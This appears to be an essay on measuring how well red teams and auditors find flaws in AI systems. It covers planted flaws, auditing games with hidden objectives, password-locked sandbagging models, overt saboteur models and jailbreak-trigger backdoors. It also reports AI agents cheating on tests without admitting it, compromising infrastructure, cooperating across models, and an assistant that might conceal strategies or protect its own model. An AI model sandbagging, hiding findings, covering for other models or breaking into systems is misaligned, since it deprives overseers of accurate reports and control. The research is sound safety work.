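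Asking a model whether it noticed a test probably isn't reliable. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. They often hadn't mentioned cheating in their written reasoning either, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the attempt. If models are equally inconsistent about mentioning tests, counting the transcripts that mention one will underestimate how often models notice.

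Differences between a test and normal use can matter a great deal even if the system doesn't recognise the test. After the July incident, OpenAI created an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. This is reassuring about ordinary customers' use, but a red team that tested the model in one setting and drew conclusions about the other could be wrong by as large a factor. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from clearer instructions and how much from the model treating the situation as real use.

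### Using the same model as the red team's assistant

A red team can try to make up for the system's advantages by using the same model as an assistant. The testers then have its knowledge and speed, and can run many copies of it. OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously use AI agents to attack their own defences. Since the incident, it has used its models to look for vulnerabilities in its critical infrastructure.

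This approach can work especially well when the adversary is another copy of the same model. If the assistant tries its best and finds nothing, a copy with the same information and computing power will probably find nothing either. Shared blind spots matter little in this case, because the adversary can't use a strategy it can't find. Those blind spots could be dangerous with human attackers, who think differently from the model.

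All of this depends on the assistant trying its best. If it finds a strategy and keeps quiet about it, the team will miss something that the deployed system can certainly find. Suppose, as an invented example, that the testers alone would find a serious strategy 20% of the time, and that the assistant would independently find and report it 90% of the time when it tries. Starting from even odds that the strategy exists, the results are:

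| How often the assistant tries its best | Team's chance of finding the strategy | Strategy exists after a null result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 92% | 7% |
| Half the time | 56% | 31% |
| Never | 20% | 44% |

An assistant may refuse to help with attacks, as one automated attacker often did in the tests by Burzyński and colleagues. Testers can at least see a refusal and ask the developer for a version without the restrictions that cause it. They will find it much harder to tell whether an assistant has searched carelessly or left something out on purpose.

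METR ran into these problems when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts of the July incident. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing and say they couldn't have done similar work in the time available without AI. But the assistants wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only partly check. One assistant initially missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and one failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

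About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly investigating its own behaviour. METR didn't notice the model lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. Better prompts improved the analysis somewhat, which suggests at least some of the errors came from poor work rather than deliberate deception.

A team could use a different model as its assistant, since that model might be less likely to protect the one being tested. But if the assistant is weaker, the team will find it harder to match the tested model's ability. A different model also isn't necessarily independent. The July agents ran on two different models and still cooperated.

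## Testing the red team itself

A developer can test how well its testers, whether people or AI assistants, find flaws by hiding some in a system and counting how many they find. Software engineers have done this since the 1970s and call it *error seeding* or *bebugging*. They borrowed the idea from a radar system whose operators watched their screens for eight hours at a stretch, looking for aircraft that rarely came. The system occasionally showed them artificial aircraft, which kept them alert and measured how many they noticed.

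### What planted flaws can measure

Suppose a developer hides 20 flaws and its red team finds 16. The team's 80% detection rate on these flaws is a direct estimate of r, its chance of finding a serious strategy. If the team also found 40 real flaws in the same search, and it finds real flaws at the same rate, there are about 40/0.8 = 50 real flaws, of which about 10 are still undiscovered. The arithmetic is the same as in capture-recapture, with the person who planted the flaws in place of the second team.

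Twenty flaws are too few for a precise estimate. A team that finds 16 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so between 3 and 31 real flaws could remain. If a new model had a 50% chance of a serious flaw before testing and the team finds nothing, the chance that one exists is between 6% and 30%.

The bigger problem is that people can plant only the flaws they can imagine. If the person who plants them knows the same techniques as the testers, the testers will do well, but their score won't measure how well they find other kinds of flaws. Suppose the team finds 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of real ones. If it has found 40 real flaws, an estimate based on the planted ones would be that 10 remain, when 60 do. A low score is easier to interpret, because a team that misses half of the flaws a colleague could imagine will probably do no better on flaws that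 nobody has imagined.

Developers could partly get around this by reusing flaws that outsiders discovered. A developer would keep the old model and its safeguards, and give them to testers who haven't heard about the flaw. This is a fairer test of imagination because nobody at the company had to think of the flaw. But there won't be many such flaws, and experienced testers will have read about the famous ones.

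### Games with a hidden flaw

The closest trials on AI systems are *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. The flaw is usually a goal or habit, so most of these games measure how well people detect a misbehaving system rather than how well they get past safeguards.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting biases in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Three of the four teams that investigated the model detected the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

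Access seems to matter a great deal in this game. Anthropic later built a replica of the model and reported that it withstands *black-box* red-teaming, in which testers can only send the model text and read its replies. When AI agents played the original game, tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were key to winning, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Even a skilled team would have been at a serious disadvantage without those tools.

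Four teams are also too few to establish a detection rate. Three successes in four tries are compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 99%, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's tests, a single agent won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Four agents would have been enough to reach 43% if they had been independent and the pooling perfect, so they probably shared blind spots or the pooling step missed some correct answers. Anthropic also developed the agents on this game, so they might do worse on a new one.

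In other games, the organisers hide one of the model's abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to train a model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. The organisers can use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability, even if the testers fail to find it.

The UK AI Security Institute used this method to imitate *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities from evaluators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one group prepared five models. Two sandbagged and three were harmless, but the group gave two of the harmless ones odd habits, such as switching languages, to arouse suspicion. A second group spent 160 person-hours examining the models without being allowed to train them, and judged only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless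 models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers.

With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the testers got two of the five right. Training on a single correct example of a task restored both sandbaggers' full ability, and the testers would probably have caught the second one given time to try this on its hacking tasks. But the same training improved some of the harmless models, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

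False alarms matter as much as misses. By the end, the testers had flagged one of the two sandbaggers and two of the three harmless models. In Kaur's formula, that makes r = 1/2 and f, the rate of false alarms, 2/3. A clean report from this team would then have raised the odds of sandbagging, multiplying them by 1.5. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate. But a developer that tests its red team only on flawed models can't calculate f, and might mistake a team that suspects every model for an excellent one.

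Anthropic's pre-release audit did much better on an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. The researcher who reviews such agents' reports in Anthropic's real audits read this agent's reports and judged all five models correctly within two hours.

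The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of them hid those flags. If Anthropic measured the combined team and then dropped the human to save time, it would be relying on a detection rate of three in three when the actual rate was one in three.

### The same flaw, planted in different ways

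A team's score also depends on how the developer plants the flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues took 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and planted each one using four training methods, producing 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model and could make ten guesses. Averaged over the tools it used, the investigator found the behaviour 51.3% of the time with the training method that made it easiest to find and 22.2% with the one that made it hardest. The investigator and the 14 behaviours were the same for both methods, so a developer could more than double its red team's score by choosing a different training method.

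The choice also affects which tools look useful. The best tool raised the investigator's overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, but on the hardest models no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most lowered it. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of planted flaw best resembles the flaws auditors will face in future models. They also warn that this kind of narrow training may leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones.

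Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, trained five small models so that a secret phrase, different for each model, would act as a universal jailbreak. They then invited the public to find the phrases, and twelve teams submitted valid entries. The best entry lowered the models' safety scores 91% as much as the planted phrases did. A middling entry lowered them about half as much, and the two weakest had almost no effect. A developer that had hired one of the weakest teams could have received a null result even though every model had a universal jailbreak.

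One participant recovered one phrase exactly and another except for its last character. On one model, the winning team found a completely different phrase that worked better than the planted one. A test that counted only planted flaws would have recorded this as a miss, so someone also has to review the other flaws that testers find. The two best entries also relied on comparing the five models, which a team testing a single model couldn't do.

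### Signs that a red team has fallen behind

A developer can run planted-flaw tests before release, but most evidence about real attackers comes after it. Several changes in that evidence would suggest that a red team is no longer competitive, though each could also have an innocent cause. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Sign | What it might look like | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
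| Outsiders find severe failures first | Outsiders were first to report 2 of 20 severe failures last year and 9 of 20 this year | The developer raised its bounty, or the model has many more users |
| The first severe break comes sooner than forecast | The developer forecast 60 days, and it took 10 | Chance, or a burst of publicity |
| New kinds of failure keep appearing | After a year of testing, a third of successful attacks are still of a new kind | The developer has blocked the old kinds, or has added features that people can attack |
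| A new team or tool quickly finds much that the old one missed | A new team reports 12 severe flaws in its first week, none of them in the old team's records | The developer had already fixed everything the old team found |
| Monitoring catches attacks that aren't in the team's records | 15% of blocked attacks match nothing the team has tried, up from 3% | The monitoring has improved |
| The price of a working jailbreak falls | Sellers ask for $500, down from $5,000 | Buyers can get the same help from a model with weaker safeguards |

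A single early break is weak evidence. If severe breaks occur at random, once every 60 days on average, the first will come within 10 days about 15% of the time. At that rate, three releases in a row would each break within 10 days less than 0.5% of the time. Before each release, the developer has to write down its forecast and what counts as severe. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide afterwards that 10 days was about what it expected. By Anthropic's account, the bypass that outsiders found within three days of Fable 5's launch would not have counted as severe.

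A developer can compare a new red team with the old one by having it test the old version of the system, with all the known flaws still in it. Suppose the old team had found 20 flaws. If the new team finds 18 of those and 12 others, it is probably better than the old one. If it finds only 4 of the 20, along with 12 others, the two teams have different strengths, and the developer should keep both.

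This second pattern appeared in *AuditBench*. When the investigator also received reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it recognised models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the reports. But it recognised a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, and its overall success rate was slightly lower. A developer that looked only at the first behaviour would have concluded that its old method was out of date.

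Rival developers are one source of new teams, and they have little reason to go easy on a competitor. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). They turned off some of the safeguards outside the models, so the exercise tested the models more than the complete systems. If companies did this regularly, each would have a check on what its own testers miss.

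Jailbreak prices are harder to interpret. A falling price is worrying only if the cheaper jailbreak works on the same model and for the same requests as the expensive one did. A steady price isn't necessarily reassuring, since people with the best jailbreaks may not sell them.

Several signs together are much stronger evidence than one if they don't share the same innocent explanation. A large increase in users could explain both a rise in outside reports and an earlier first break, but not why five new hires find a dozen severe flaws in a version that the old team had declared clean. The test with a new team also works when attackers keep their discoveries secret.

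### Deciding in advance how to respond

These signs help only if the developer acts on them. In the 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer releases the model only if the risk estimated from tests is below the threshold. After release, its red team keeps looking for jailbreaks, sometimes spending months on a single search. The developer must respond within one month of predicting from the evaluations that risk will pass the threshold, so it doesn't wait for someone to cause harm.

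The developer uses the uplift model to work out what would happen if the safeguards suddenly failed, and has to show that risk would stay below the threshold for at least the month it needs to respond.

Continued testing can make a red team look better than it is. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers will eventually get requests they have already fulfilled, so they will know the answers. They will probably fulfill these requests faster, which could hide a decline in their ability to find new jailbreaks. The developer can reduce this problem by adding new requests and new testers. Planting an occasional flaw would help with boredom, as the artificial aircraft did for the radar operators.

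### Whether a month is enough

Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and expect developers to respond as fast as they can. Whether it is short enough depends on a simple condition:

time to notice + time to respond < time until risk passes the threshold.

With the three months from their simulation and a one-month response, the developer has two months to find out that a universal jailbreak exists.

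In 2026, noticing a problem sometimes took much longer than fixing it. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 ready less than three weeks after the export-control order. But some of Trim's bypasses apparently still worked almost 12 weeks after they appeared on a criminal forum, and Anthropic took about three months to discover its models' break-ins during tests. A delay that long would use up the whole three months before the response began. A universal jailbreak, which neither case involved, might have attracted attention sooner, and Anthropic may have known about Trim's bypasses and considered them minor.

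More capable models also give developers less time to respond to a jailbreak. If a misuse project takes ten weeks with a jailbroken model, a developer that blocks the jailbreak after a month interrupts anyone who started when it appeared. If a better model cuts the project to three weeks, those people finish before the block. Others may already be halfway through a project when the jailbreak appears and need even less time. Clymer and colleagues include such people in their simulation, but leave harms that take only a few days as an open problem.

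A month is too long when the adversary is a group of AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over several clusters in less than 13 hours. To stop such an attack, a developer needs monitoring that raises an alarm within minutes and staff with the authority to shut down the runs immediately. In its own incident the same month, the UK AI Security Institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the alert came three days after the first unsanctioned action.

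Against novices, a month is probably enough to respond if the developer hears about a new jailbreak in time. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release. A drill could also measure how quickly they notice a jailbreak. An outside group could post one that unlocks only a dummy answer in places where attackers trade real ones, then time how long the developer takes to find the post and block the jailbreak. If risk takes three months to pass the threshold, a developer that took 50 days to find the post and 30 to block the jailbreak would have 10 days to spare. It would be almost three weeks late if a more capable model reduced the three months to two.
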